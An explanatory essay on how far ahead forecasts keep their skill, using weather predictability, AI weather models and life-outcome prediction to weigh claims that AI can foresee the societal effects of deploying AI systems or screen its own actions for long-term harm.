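# How far ahead the societal consequences of AI deployment can be predicted

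## What it means to predict with skill

Researchers who study predictability ask how far ahead a system can be forecast, and why forecasts get worse as they reach further. Meteorologists developed most of the field's concepts, since they issue forecasts every day and learn within days or weeks whether they were right. Ecologists and social scientists have since asked the same questions about animal populations, economies and wars. The questions also apply to AI deployment. When a company or government is about to release an AI system, such as a tutor for every school in a country, someone may claim to know how it will affect jobs, schools or politics in one, five or twenty years. The value of that claim depends on how quickly such forecasts lose accuracy as they reach further ahead.

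Two claims need testing. The first is that AI could predict the long-term consequences of deploying a system before anyone decides whether to deploy it. The second is that an AI system could plan safely over long horizons by predicting the consequences of its own actions and rejecting those that would lead to harm.

Several projects and proposals depend on predicting an action's effects before it is taken. *The Simulation Company*, a statement by Simile, a firm that simulates populations with AI agents based on real people, offers the prospect of being able "to preview the effect before triggering the cause", and says that customers already test policy changes this way. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write out chains of social events that might follow from a piece of advice, and label each event as arriving within days, months or years. The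 most demanding proposal for planning is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). It calls for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, which by its definition require a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings) that covers all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead proposes a guardrail in which one AI estimates the probability that another's proposed action will lead to harm, including long-term harm. If the probability is too high, it raises a warning that can block the action.

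### Accuracy and skill

The lead time of a forecast is the time between making it and the moment it refers to. A baseline is a simple forecast that needs no insight, such as the historical average, the base rate (how often events of this kind happen) or "no change". Skill is the amount by which a forecast beats a stated baseline. A forecast can be accurate without being skilful, because some things are easy to forecast. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of weather scientists, explains in its guide that a forecaster may be accurate only because the weather was easy to predict, and that comparison with a baseline accounts for this.

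The usual skill score is

skill = 1 − (forecast error ÷ baseline error).

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one goes negative.

The usual error measure for yes/no events is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for "it happened" and 0 for "it did not". Lower is better. Take an event that occurs in 10% of comparable cases. Someone who says 10% every time is off by 0.9 in one case out of ten and by 0.1 in the other nine, which gives 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. Someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25. A forecaster who scores 0.08 does far better than the 50% forecast, but their skill relative to the base rate is only 1 − 0.08/0.09, or 11%.

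A forecaster who always states the base rate b gets an average Brier score of b × (1 − b). At a base rate of 1%, that is 0.0099, which takes no insight to achieve. Forecasts of rare disasters therefore get low (good) Brier scores almost automatically, and readers can't take a low score on such questions as a sign of foresight unless the baseline score is reported with it.

The skill horizon is the lead time beyond which a forecast no longer beats its baseline. The idea comes from a paper on weather forecasting, *The Forecast Skill Horizon* (Buizza and Leutbecher, 2015). Its baseline was climatology, the distribution of past weather for the place and season. In *The ecological forecast limit revisited*, Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2024) note that "forecast horizon" has meant the limit itself in some ecological work, but the period a forecast covers in meteorology. They say that computing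 a limit requires something to check the forecast against, a scoring function, and a tolerance for error, which the baseline often supplies.

Sun and colleagues' event chains do not meet those requirements. The model grades each event's likelihood as low, medium or high. The reported gains are on safety benchmarks and 100 prompts with non-obvious harms, and nobody compared a projected event with what later occurred. The method may well make advice more careful, but the skill horizon of its projections is unknown.

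The horizon also depends on the choice of baseline. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* points out that a forecast gets a lower skill score against a weighted mixture of "the usual average" and "no change" than against either alone, because the mixture predicts better. A weaker baseline raises the score. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the forecasting blogger niplav defines the horizon as the range at which forecasts are only as good as random guessing. For the 10% event above, a forecaster whose Brier score worsens from 0.05 towards 0.25 falls behind the base rate at 0.09 but can go on beating random guessing long after that.

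### Scores from different fields

Holdout R², the share of variation in new cases that a model explains, is useful for comparing predictions about people with weather forecasts. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) computes it as 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the average of the training data. It is therefore a skill score with that average as the baseline.

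Weather forecasters score forecast maps by anomaly correlation, which subtracts the climatological average from both the forecast and the observed weather and then correlates what remains. Without the subtraction, a model would score higher just for predicting that January is colder than July. Forecasts are usually considered useful down to a score of 0.6. Below that, according to ECMWF's current user guide, the predicted positions of large weather systems have no forecasting value. ECMWF's single control forecast typically falls to 0.6 at day 8 or 9, and the average of its ensemble (many runs from slightly different starting conditions) does so at about day 10.

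The threshold is a rule of thumb that forecasters found by experience. An older edition of the guide, ECMWF (2015), puts the break-even point with the climatological average at a correlation of 0.5. This follows algebraically if forecasts vary as much as real weather does. Their squared error is then 2 × (1 − correlation) times that of the climatological average, so skill equals 2 × correlation − 1. Skill is therefore zero at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.2 at a correlation of 0.6.

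| Measure | What it scores | Value at the baseline | Perfect value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Probabilities of yes/no events | b × (1 − b), e.g. 0.09 for a 10% base rate | 0 |
| Holdout R² | Predictions for cases the model never saw | 0 | 1 |
| Anomaly correlation | Maps of departures from the climatological average | 0.5, if the forecast varies as much as the weather | 1 |

The best models in the study by Salganik and colleagues reached a holdout R² of about 0.2 for teenagers' school grades. Weather forecasts nine days out have a similar score, but the two scores use different baselines, so they do not show whether grades are about as predictable as the weather at that range. The weather baseline accounts for the place and the season, while the grades baseline is one average for every child. Most of the 0.2 disappears when the grades models are compared with a better baseline, a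 regression on four variables. Anomaly correlation also depends on the weather regime. It can be low in ordinary westerly flow and quite high when an unusual pattern sits over a region.

Pooling unlike cases causes a subtler distortion. Suppose half the questions in a set concern events with a base rate of 2% and half concern events with a base rate of 60%. The pooled base rate is 31%, and a forecaster who always says 31% gets a Brier score of 0.214. A forecaster who knows only which half each question belongs to, and so says 2% or 60%, scores 0.130. That counts as 39% skill, even though this forecaster cannot tell apart any two questions in the same half. The Joint Working Group warns of this inflation in weather records.

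People ask different questions about the distant future than about next week, which makes it hard to compare accuracy across lead times. In nearly 50,000 forecasts from the public forecasting site Metaculus, niplav found almost no relation between lead time and accuracy across the whole set, although forecasts on any one question generally improved as its resolution approached. Fitting the same type of curve to these data gave a horizon of one day when comparing questions with each other, 3.6 years when comparing all forecasts, and about 5 × 10²⁰ years when averaging within questions. None of these is a credible estimate of how far ahead people can predict. Measuring how skill decays requires holding the target and the baseline fixed and varying only the lead time. There is little data for doing this with long-range forecasts, since most of them can't be compared with a baseline, as Luke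 Muehlhauser observed in a 2019 passage that niplav quotes.

### Limits of the world and limits of method

A forecast can fail because the forecaster's model or data were inadequate, or because nobody could have forecast the system. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes practical predictability, which is how far ahead one can forecast with existing models and data, from intrinsic predictability, which is how far ahead one could forecast with a near-perfect model and almost perfect knowledge of the present state. For day-to-day weather outside the tropics, the paper puts the practical limit at around ten days and the intrinsic limit at roughly two weeks. Better instruments, faster computers and better AI can extend the practical limit, but not beyond the intrinsic one.

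A track record directly measures only the practical limit. Researchers have to infer the intrinsic limit, usually by comparing runs of a model and a slightly altered copy of it, so the estimate is only as trustworthy as the model and can change with different tools. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports skilful forecasts of past weather to at least 33 days, after an optimisation procedure had adjusted the starting conditions. It is still unknown whether anyone could find such starting conditions in real time.

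There is no near-perfect model of society to run against a copy of itself. A poor record in forecasting elections or labour markets therefore establishes only a practical limit, and someone could still argue that a much more capable AI would do better. To rule that out, one would need to explain why society itself destroys the information that forecasts need, as the atmosphere does through the rapid growth of tiny errors.

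### What the forecast is about

How far ahead a forecast can be skillful depends on the target as well as the system. With the same model of the atmosphere, Buizza and Leutbecher found horizons of 16 to 23 days for conditions at a single point and moment, and considerably longer horizons for averages over areas and periods. Claims about the effects of AI mix at least three kinds of target.

One person's outcome, such as whether a particular clerk keeps her job, is hard to predict because much of what decides it is specific to her and missing from any dataset. Fortune (2026) reported that Aaru, a start-up selling AI simulations of whole populations, had tried to simulate Donald Trump and the central banker Jerome Powell but could not accurately predict outcomes, even with decades of their public statements.

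A forecast of a single event is hard to check. If someone gives a 70% chance that a parliament will ban an AI system by a given date and the ban fails, that alone does not make the forecast wrong. Only a set of comparable forecasts can show whether the probabilities were accurate, but the national release of a new kind of AI system happens once.

Averages over many people are often easier to predict than individual outcomes, because individual accidents cancel out. If 10,000 workers each have an independent 5% chance of losing their job in a year, about 500 will lose it, and the typical deviation is only 22. The deviation is this small only because the chances are independent. A recession, or a new system that every employer adopts in the same month, raises all the chances together, and averaging over more workers does not reduce the error this causes. So an average that is very predictable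 in ordinary times can be hard to predict in the case the forecaster cares about most.

### Outcomes and effects

An outcome forecast is a prediction of what will happen, while an effect forecast is a prediction of the difference a decision will make. Suppose a ministry introduces an AI tutor, and a forecaster predicts that national mathematics scores will rise by four points in three years. They do, but a new curriculum would have raised them by three points without the tutor. The forecaster predicted the outcome correctly but never addressed the tutor's effect, which was one point.

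Understanding is also possible without accurate prediction. A good experiment can establish the average effect of a school programme even when no one can predict how any given child will turn out. Salganik and colleagues ask how a dataset used in more than 750 articles could yield such weak predictions. One answer they consider is that understanding can come from causal inference, and that prediction is a poor measure of it.

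Both claims about AI are claims about effects, explicitly so in Simile's slogan. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that compares the predicted odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it abstains, and blocks the action if the excess passes a threshold. Which actions the guardrail allows therefore depends on the quality of the prediction. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that "an inaccurate future can make an unsafe action appear acceptable".

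Effect forecasts are harder to check than outcome forecasts because they compare two futures, one with the system and one without it, and only one of them happens. Randomised trials address this by giving the system to some groups and withholding it from others. This works well for a tutor over a school year, but not for a whole country over twenty years, because there is no second copy of the country without the tutor. Most track records therefore concern outcomes. They are only indirect evidence about effect forecasts, because an effect can be easier or harder to forecast than an outcome, depending on how much the two futures have in common.

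### Beyond the skill horizon

A forecaster who has lost all skill can still use the baseline, which can be informative. Nobody knows whether it will rain in Rome on a given day next July, but records from past Julys give a usable probability. Well-built forecasting systems fall back on such records automatically. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues, 2026) reports that a weather model's forecasts, tested at lead times of up to 126 days, settled stably towards climatology, the long-term statistics of past weather.

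ECMWF calculates that if a forecast still varies as much as real weather past the horizon, when its information has run out, its typical error is 41% larger than that of the climatological average. The same holds for any quantity scored this way. If a forecaster with no skill at that range writes a scenario for 2046 with exact employment figures, those figures will on average be less accurate than the historical mean.

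Probabilities near the baseline can also be enough to act on. The Joint Working Group distinguishes the quality of a forecast from its value to a decision-maker. It gives the example of fog at airports, where missing an event is so serious that deliberate over-warning may be justified. Similarly, a regulator who believes that one release in fifty causes serious harm can ask all fifty developers for a recovery plan without any skill at predicting which release will be harmful.

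This fallback requires a historical record. ECMWF can compute its model climate from forecasts re-run for the past 20 years. For a new kind of AI system, somebody has to choose the comparison cases. An AI tutor, for example, could be compared with earlier classroom software or with private human tuition. If those two histories differ, the choice changes the baseline and therefore the measured skill of every forecast about the tutor.

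## How small errors put an end to weather forecasts

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere, which meteorologists call the analysis. A computer model then uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how that state will change, a few minutes at a time. Nothing in these equations is random, so the same starting state always gives the same forecast. But the analysis is never exactly right, because weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps in their coverage and their instruments have errors. The errors in the analysis grow as the calculation runs, until the forecast is no closer to the real weather than the weather on a random day from the same season would be.

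### Exponential growth

In the simplest account, a small error doubles in a fixed time whatever its size. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerable level, so

horizon = doubling time × log₂(tolerable error ÷ initial error).

If the error doubles every two days and the largest tolerable error is 32 times the initial one, the forecast lasts five doublings, or ten days. Halving the initial error adds one doubling, or two days. Cutting it to a tenth adds 2 × log₂ 10, or about 6.6 days. Each further day requires cutting the remaining initial error by about 30%, and thirty further days would require an initial error some 33,000 times smaller. But as long as the doubling time stays at two days, accurate enough measurements would allow forecasts any distance ahead.

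Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, published a system of three equations in 1963 that behaves like this, and it became the standard example of chaos. As Palmer (2024) explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, a small enough initial error in this system allows a forecast of any length, so the system does not show why weather forecasts have a limit, although people often think it does. It does show that predictability varies from one starting state to another. Forecasters therefore use the spread of an ensemble, typically of 50 runs, to judge how far to trust that day's forecast.

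### Why the gains shrink

Lorenz made the argument for a fixed limit in a different paper, published in 1969. The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes. A low-pressure system a thousand kilometres across contains clouds, and each cloud contains turbulent eddies. In the 1972 talk that gave the butterfly effect its name, Lorenz noted that errors in the position and strength of low-pressure systems double in about three days, errors in clouds double faster, and errors in eddies faster still. The equations of motion link all these sizes. Even if someone observed the low-pressure systems perfectly, their forecasts would eventually fail, because errors in the unobserved eddies would spread to the clouds and then to the low-pressure systems.

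Palmer works out how this limits the benefit of better equipment. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 km wide in the best global models of 2024, and treats the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose observations are perfect, this false uniformity is the only source of error, and forecasts are good for seven days. A more powerful computer then allows the width of the boxes to be halved. If errors on the newly resolved scale double in half the time, the improvement adds only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and the one after that less than a day. The total, 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), never exceeds 14 days, however small the boxes become.

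The factor of one half is only for illustration. Douglas Lilly, a theorist of turbulence, derived a factor in the early 1970s from the turnover time of an eddy, which is the time the air in it takes to travel the eddy's own width. In three-dimensional turbulence the speed of an eddy falls with the cube root of its size. Halving the size therefore multiplies the speed by 0.79 and the turnover time by 0.5 ÷ 0.79, or 0.63. If an error needs about one turnover time to spread to eddies twice as large, then an error that begins in infinitely small eddies reaches the largest ones, whose turnover time is T, after

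T × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = T ÷ (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 T.

Eddies smaller than about a thousandth of the largest size, which is ten halvings down, together contribute only 1% of this total. Observing all of them perfectly would extend a two-week forecast by a few hours.

Whether the sum is finite depends on how the atmosphere's energy is spread over motions of different sizes. If the energy falls off steeply enough towards small sizes, turnover times stop shrinking, each term in the series is as large as the one before, and there is no fixed limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. Observations show such a steep fall for large weather systems and a shallower one below roughly 400 km. The case for a fixed limit therefore depends on the smaller motions, which the AI models discussed below represent poorly.

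Shen, Pielke and Zeng (2024), in *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates*, object to the way later writers have merged the two arguments. Lorenz calculated when the error in each of 21 wavelength bands, from 40,000 km down to 38 metres, would reach its maximum, and got 16.8 days for the longest band. He did not use turnover times, and Shen and colleagues find no constant factor of 0.63 in his figures. They also show that whether the series converges depends on how one divides up the scales. The sum is finite if each wavelength is half the one before, but it grows without limit if the wavenumbers (the number of waves that fit around the globe) are evenly spaced. This objection is stronger against the exact number than against the idea of a finite limit, because halving reflects a physical assumption that errors spread to motions about twice as large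 in about one turnover, while even spacing would count a full turnover for each of thousands of tiny steps. Lorenz's model was also linear and left out the process by which temperature contrasts feed mid-latitude storms.

The 1969 argument explains how a deterministic system could have a limit on prediction that better measurement cannot extend, but it does not establish how far ahead that limit is. When Palmer wrote, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion have this property. The question is related to one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems, on whether those equations always have smooth and unique solutions.

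### Where "two weeks" came from

The familiar two-week limit is older than Lorenz's argument. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues on the feasibility of observing the whole globe. They introduced small errors into the best general circulation models of the day, found a doubling time of five days in the most realistic one, and put the limit at "about two weeks in the winter and somewhat longer in the summer". At that rate, an error doubles 2.8 times in two weeks, growing sevenfold. Charney and his colleagues thus extrapolated the limit with the exponential formula, from a model much too coarse to contain the small motions that Lorenz's argument depends on.

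Others at the time gave different numbers. Lorenz wrote of "an intrinsic range of predictability of perhaps three weeks" and stressed that he could not rigorously defend the assumptions behind it. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* describes the two-week limit, like Moore's law in computing, as a reasonable extrapolation from early results rather than a law of physics.

Modern estimates use far better models. Zhang and colleagues arrived at their figure of roughly two weeks by running ECMWF's 9-km model in groups of ten forecasts from each of six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. In one set, the starting states differed by as much as the uncertainty in real estimates of the atmosphere's current state. In the other, they differed by a tenth as much. Forecasts in the first set had drifted as far apart as weather maps picked at random after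 10 to 12 days, and those in the second after 14 to 15 days.

These results show the shrinking gains directly. Zhang and colleagues infer that halving today's initial error would buy about two days, exactly as in the example above with a two-day doubling time. If growth stayed exponential, a tenfold cut would then buy 6.6 days. In the model it buys three to five. They fit the growth with the equation

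rate of error growth = (αε + β)(1 − ε),

where ε is the error as a fraction of its maximum. The α term is ordinary exponential growth in large weather systems. The β term is the error that thunderstorms and other small processes feed in even when the large systems start out perfect, and the last factor slows growth as the error approaches its maximum. With β at zero, a perfect start would stay perfect. With any positive β, a forecast that starts without error reaches a given ε after a finite time,

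t = ln[(αε + β) ÷ (β(1 − ε))] ÷ (α + β).

If, for example, α corresponds to errors doubling every two days and β is 0.001 per day, the error grows from zero to half its maximum in about 17 days, and no improvement in the analysis can lengthen that time. When Zhang and colleagues put an initial error of one ten-billionth into their fitted equation, the curve was almost the same as for the tenfold cut. They suggest that further improvement might gain only hours or even minutes.

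The results come from only six starting dates, but they were similar in summer and winter and in both hemispheres. A single pair of ten-day forecasts with a 3-km American model showed similar error growth. It remains uncertain how well the models represent the real atmosphere, since all such experiments rely on them. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* reports that Judt's experiments, which used models fine enough to simulate thunderstorms directly, found a limit of 17 days in mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Estimates also vary by several days depending on how much error the researcher tolerates.

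Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), describe three physical stages of error growth. Tiny errors grow first where air is rising and water vapour is condensing, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds in two forecasts that started out nearly identical are completely different. Pressure waves and outflowing air then carry the differences away from the clouds, and the Earth's rotation shapes them into disturbances of the larger flow. These disturbances finally grow until they affect weather patterns the size of a continent or an ocean.

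Today's forecasts skip the first two stages because the analysis already contains errors in the large patterns, which start growing at once. The butterfly effect would become the main limit only if initial errors fell to about 10% of their present size. In practice, the quality of the analysis and the model still limits how far ahead forecasts can reach, and there is room for improvement.

Forecasters have extended the range of useful forecasts by about a day per decade. Zhang and colleagues report that ECMWF's useful forecasts reached about 7 days ahead in the late 1980s and about 10 days by the late 2010s. For Atlantic hurricanes, five-day forecasts of position had a smaller average error in 2016 than two-day forecasts had in 1990. The figures given earlier from ECMWF's current guide remain in that range. *Exploring the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with Machine Learning Models* (Hakim,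 Vonich and Snyder, 2025) cites a 2022 estimate that the limit lies about five days beyond the ECMWF model, and that forecasters would need 40 to 50 years to reach it at the recent rate of improvement.

### AI models and the thirty-day forecasts

AI weather models learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of motion. Developers train a neural network on about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. The network learns to predict the atmosphere's state about 6 to 24 hours ahead, and makes longer forecasts by taking its own output as the next input. The best of these models beat physics-based ones on many standard measures with a tiny fraction of the computation, and leading forecasting centres are bringing them into daily use. But they have not made forecasts useful much further ahead. *Missing the Butterfly and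 Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that forecasts from Pangu-Weather, a Huawei model, were useful for 9.3 days.

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim challenged the limit by testing how long a forecast could last if it started from the best possible initial state. They ran GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, from the standard analysis and compared its forecast with the weather that followed. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how to change each number in the starting state to bring the forecast closer to the actual weather. They adjusted the state slightly in that direction, ran the forecast again, and repeated this up to 100 times. They first fitted only two days of weather, then lengthened the period three days at a time.

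They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. At ten days, forecasts from the adjusted starting states had 86% less error on average than forecasts from the standard analysis, and the smallest improvement was 77%. For 61 of the dates, they extended the fit to 32 days. In these forecasts the anomaly correlation, the map score described earlier, stayed above the usual threshold of 0.6 until day 27.5 and remained statistically significant until day 33. The error at day 15 was about the same as GraphCast's usual error at day 5.

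Vonich and Hakim ruled out some simple explanations for the gains. An AI model can lower its average error by smoothing its forecasts, but the adjusted forecasts stayed about as varied as real weather for most variables. The gains also held in twelve cases that used a different reanalysis both to start the forecasts and to check them. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in analyses. On average, they strengthened the circulation that lifts air near the equator and lowers it in the subtropics, and there is separate evidence that this circulation is too weak in the original reanalysis.

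The adjusted states helped much less in a second model, Pangu-Weather. They reduced its error by at most 21%, at day four, compared with 62% in GraphCast at the same lead time, and they made some forecasts worse. In an earlier case study of the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, the researchers had found similar gains in both models and concluded that model error played no critical part. The larger sample overturned that conclusion. Some of the difference is technical, because Pangu-Weather runs on a finer grid and takes one starting state instead of GraphCast's two. But a large part of each adjustment appears to offset GraphCast's own errors. If the adjustments had mainly brought the analysis closer to the real atmosphere, Pangu-Weather should have benefited from most of them.

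A forecaster could not have found these starting states in time, because the procedure uses the weather of the coming month to choose the state from which to predict it. Adding the average adjustment to every analysis, a simpler approach, reduced the error by only 1 to 2%. Reusing the previous day's adjustment also looks unpromising, because the adjustments for temperature and wind lost most of their resemblance to one another within a day or two. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the method stopped improving forecasts at about 14 days, and the researchers had to store every number in 64 bits to go further. Hakim and colleagues call the benefit for forecasting "less clear" than the benefit for reconstructing past weather.

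The experiment shows that GraphCast has starting states whose forecasts stay close to the real weather for a month. This is compatible with the traditional limit, which concerns how quickly two almost identical states drift apart. Vonich and Hakim found that small random differences in GraphCast double in about a day, so they grow about a thousandfold in ten days and a millionfold in twenty. A forecaster who slightly misses the ideal starting state therefore soon loses the extra accuracy it would have given.

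### Do AI models contain the butterfly effect?

A deeper objection is that AI models may be unsuited to finding the limit, because they lack the fast growth of small errors that is supposed to cause it. In 2023 Selz and Craig divided the usual initial uncertainty by a thousand and compared Pangu-Weather with a physics-based model. The tiny errors grew rapidly within hours in the physics-based model but slowly in Pangu-Weather. According to a summary from LMU Munich, Craig's university, the AI model "would significantly overestimate the predictability of the atmosphere".

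In a 2026 study, Selz and Craig repeated the test on six AI models of very different designs. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some, including Pangu-Weather, each cut in the initial error lengthened the forecast by the same amount, down to a thousandth of today's error, as in the exponential formula. In the physics-based model, the forecast length levelled off at 12 to 13 days by the same measure. In GraphCast and a few others, errors grew faster at first and there were signs of a limit, but Selz and Craig traced these to rounding noise from the graphics processors that run such models. The noise disappeared when two of the models were run on an ordinary processor.

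Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced the cause to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They used a simplified atmosphere with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones, and trained twelve networks of identical design on versions of its history that varied in completeness. Networks trained on all the variables at the finest time step reproduced the explosive error growth and forecast the slow variables badly. Networks trained on only the slow variables at long intervals forecast them about seven times more accurately, and their errors grew about eight times more slowly than errors in the true system.

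The same study trained networks to predict past weather from present weather. Physical equations fail at this because friction and mixing erase small differences as time runs forward, so running the equations backwards makes small errors grow rapidly. A network trained on daily reanalysis maps could still predict weather up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. It had evidently learned a smoother and more reversible system than the real atmosphere.

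Pangu-Weather allows a test at full scale because Huawei trained separate versions for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With one-hour steps, Hassanzadeh and colleagues saw small errors grow quickly, much as in a physical model, and the useful range dropped from 9.3 days to 2.0. This evidence is weaker than the experiment with the simplified atmosphere, because the one-hour version takes 24 steps where the daily version takes one, and every step adds some error of its own. The butterfly-like growth therefore may not account for the whole drop, and the researchers do not claim to have found the real butterfly effect in Pangu-Weather.

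Vonich and Hakim draw the opposite conclusion from the missing error growth. They argue that their forecasts tracked the real atmosphere, and that if small errors set a two-week limit, no starting state should have worked for a month. They think the small scales may affect the large ones only weakly, in which case AI models lose little by leaving them out. A sceptic can reply that the optimiser used the later weather to choose the starting state. If thunderstorms on day 9 push a storm track off course, the optimiser can build that push into the starting state, because in a chaotic model a small early change can produce almost any later one. But the optimiser had only two atmospheric states to adjust and 128 to match, and ten times as many iterations brought no appreciable further gain, so it could not steer the forecast at will.

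Ordinary forecasts can't settle the dispute, since their initial errors are too large for the butterfly effect to matter. Starting a physics-based model from the adjusted states would be a better test, which Vonich and Hakim name as future work. For now, the estimates of two to three weeks come from physical models that contain the relevant process but may exaggerate its reach, while the thirty-day result comes from a model that mostly lacks it. The thirty-day result also depends on information that no forecaster has.

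### Long simulations and unprecedented weather

An AI model can keep producing weather maps long after its forecasts have stopped being useful. In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) ran eight AI models for two simulated years each, in 2,920 six-hour steps. FourCastNet reached impossible values within about ten days, and GraphCast after roughly a year. Pangu-Weather stayed within bounds, but after about four months it stopped reproducing the seasons and settled into an unchanging state. Aurora and SFNO still produced a realistic seasonal cycle near the surface at the end of the two years.

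The simulated weather was realistic but did not match what occurred. Lehmann and colleagues gave the Aurora model the atmosphere of 1 January labelled as June, and within days it was producing June weather. When they started it from a picture of a cat, it still produced plausible weather maps. At long range, the date determines the kind of weather the model produces, and the starting state determines only which of many possible weather histories it generates. For a given day next year, such a map is less accurate than the historical average, which the model of Rauba and colleagues reverts to at that range.

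Good average scores can also hide failures in the cases that matter most. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) covers every case in 2020 in which heat, cold or wind at some location was more extreme than anything in the AI models' training data for that place and month, including 162,751 heat records. Over the whole year, most of the AI models predicted temperature better than ECMWF's physics-based model, and all of them predicted wind better. But the physics-based model was more accurate on the records at nearly all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their severity. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if their forecasts for each place had a soft upper limit.

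Selecting events because they turned out extreme favours any model that predicts extremes too often. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record, and the physics-based model still did better. One exception is that GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 well, possibly because similar events had happened in other regions. If an event has no parallel anywhere, a network has no such examples to learn from.

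### What outlasts the limit

The limit of two to three weeks applies to forecasts of the atmosphere's state at a given moment, such as where a storm will be on Thursday afternoon. Some other quantities can be predicted further ahead, and others less far.

| What the forecast is about | How far ahead | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wind patterns smaller than 200 km | Under 3 days | Intrinsic, from model experiments |
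| Wind patterns smaller than 1,000 km | Under 10 days | Intrinsic, from model experiments |
| Large mid-latitude weather systems | About 10 days now, 14 to 17 at best | Practical and intrinsic |
| Probabilities for conditions at one place and moment | 16 to 23 days | Measured against climatology |
| Averages over weeks and large regions | Beyond three weeks | Measured against climatology |
| El Niño | Roughly six months to a year | Practical |
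| Response of the climate to a known change | Decades | Conditional on the change |

Averages can be predicted further ahead than single days because averaging suppresses the part of the weather that nobody can predict. Suppose that a slow influence, such as unusually warm sea water offshore, accounts for 10% of the variance of daily temperature at some place, and passing weather systems account for the other 90%. A forecaster who knows only the slow influence can explain at most 10% of the variation between single days. If the passing systems change every five days or so, a 30-day month contains about six independent ones, and averaging over the month cuts their variance to a sixth, from 90% to 15% of the daily total. The slow part stays at 10%, so it makes up 10 ÷ 25, or 40%, of the variance of the monthly mean. The same knowledge therefore gives a much better forecast of the month than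 of any single day. Without a predictable slow influence, the monthly mean would be as unpredictable as the days.

The ocean is the main source of such slow influences, because water stores far more heat than air and changes over months. In an El Niño, the surface of the tropical Pacific stays unusually warm for most of a year and shifts rainfall and temperature across several continents. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* recounts that Lorenz, in his later work, named El Niño and the associated pressure changes among the most prominent features with some extended-range predictability. Forecasts of El Niño usually beat a baseline of "no change" for about half a year and sometimes longer, though forecasts that span the northern spring are the most difficult. They help estimate the odds of a wet season in Peru, but not which days will be wet. Persistence helps prediction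 in the same way outside the atmosphere, including in politics, where some conditions change slowly.

Climate projections reach further still, because they do not depend on the starting state. We can predict that Rome will be warmer in July 2050 than in January 2050 without knowing today's weather, because the sun will be higher in July. The effect of a rise in carbon dioxide can be predicted in a similar way. A climate modeller can run a model many times with the extra gas and many times without it. Within a few weeks the individual storms in any two runs have nothing in common, but averages over decades differ consistently between the runs with the extra gas and the runs without it. A forecast of that difference is an effect forecast, in the terms used earlier, and here the effect is far more predictable than the outcome.

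The climate projection holds only for a stated path of emissions, and which path people will follow is a question about society. The projection also depends on the extra gas pushing the climate in the same direction every day for decades, on physicists understanding how the gas traps heat, and on the push being large enough to stand out once the weather is averaged. A single small disturbance has none of these advantages. If Lorenz was right, the flap of a butterfly's wings also changes all the world's weather after a few weeks, but nobody can predict whether it will bring a given town more storms or fewer.

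A model that learns from past weather can reproduce the climate of its training period in detail and still be wrong about how that climate would respond to changed conditions. AI climate models can now run stably for decades, and one has run for a thousand years. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues point to experiments in which simplified data-driven models with missing variables failed to reproduce the response to a changed condition.

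## Why individual lives are hard to predict

Researchers have no equations for a human life like those weather forecasters use for the movement of air, so they look for patterns in the records of many people and test those patterns on others. These tests measure how well lives can be predicted with the available data and methods, but they don't establish how predictable lives are in principle.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

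The best-known test used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Interviewers had questioned the parents, teachers and children, visited the homes and given the children psychological tests. By 2017 they had also collected data at age 15 that outside researchers had not yet seen, so Salganik and colleagues ran a competition to predict six outcomes at that age. The outcomes were the child's grades and grit (perseverance), whether the family had suffered material hardship or been evicted, and whether the main carer had been laid off or taken part in job training. Participants received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine. Valid entries came from 160 teams.

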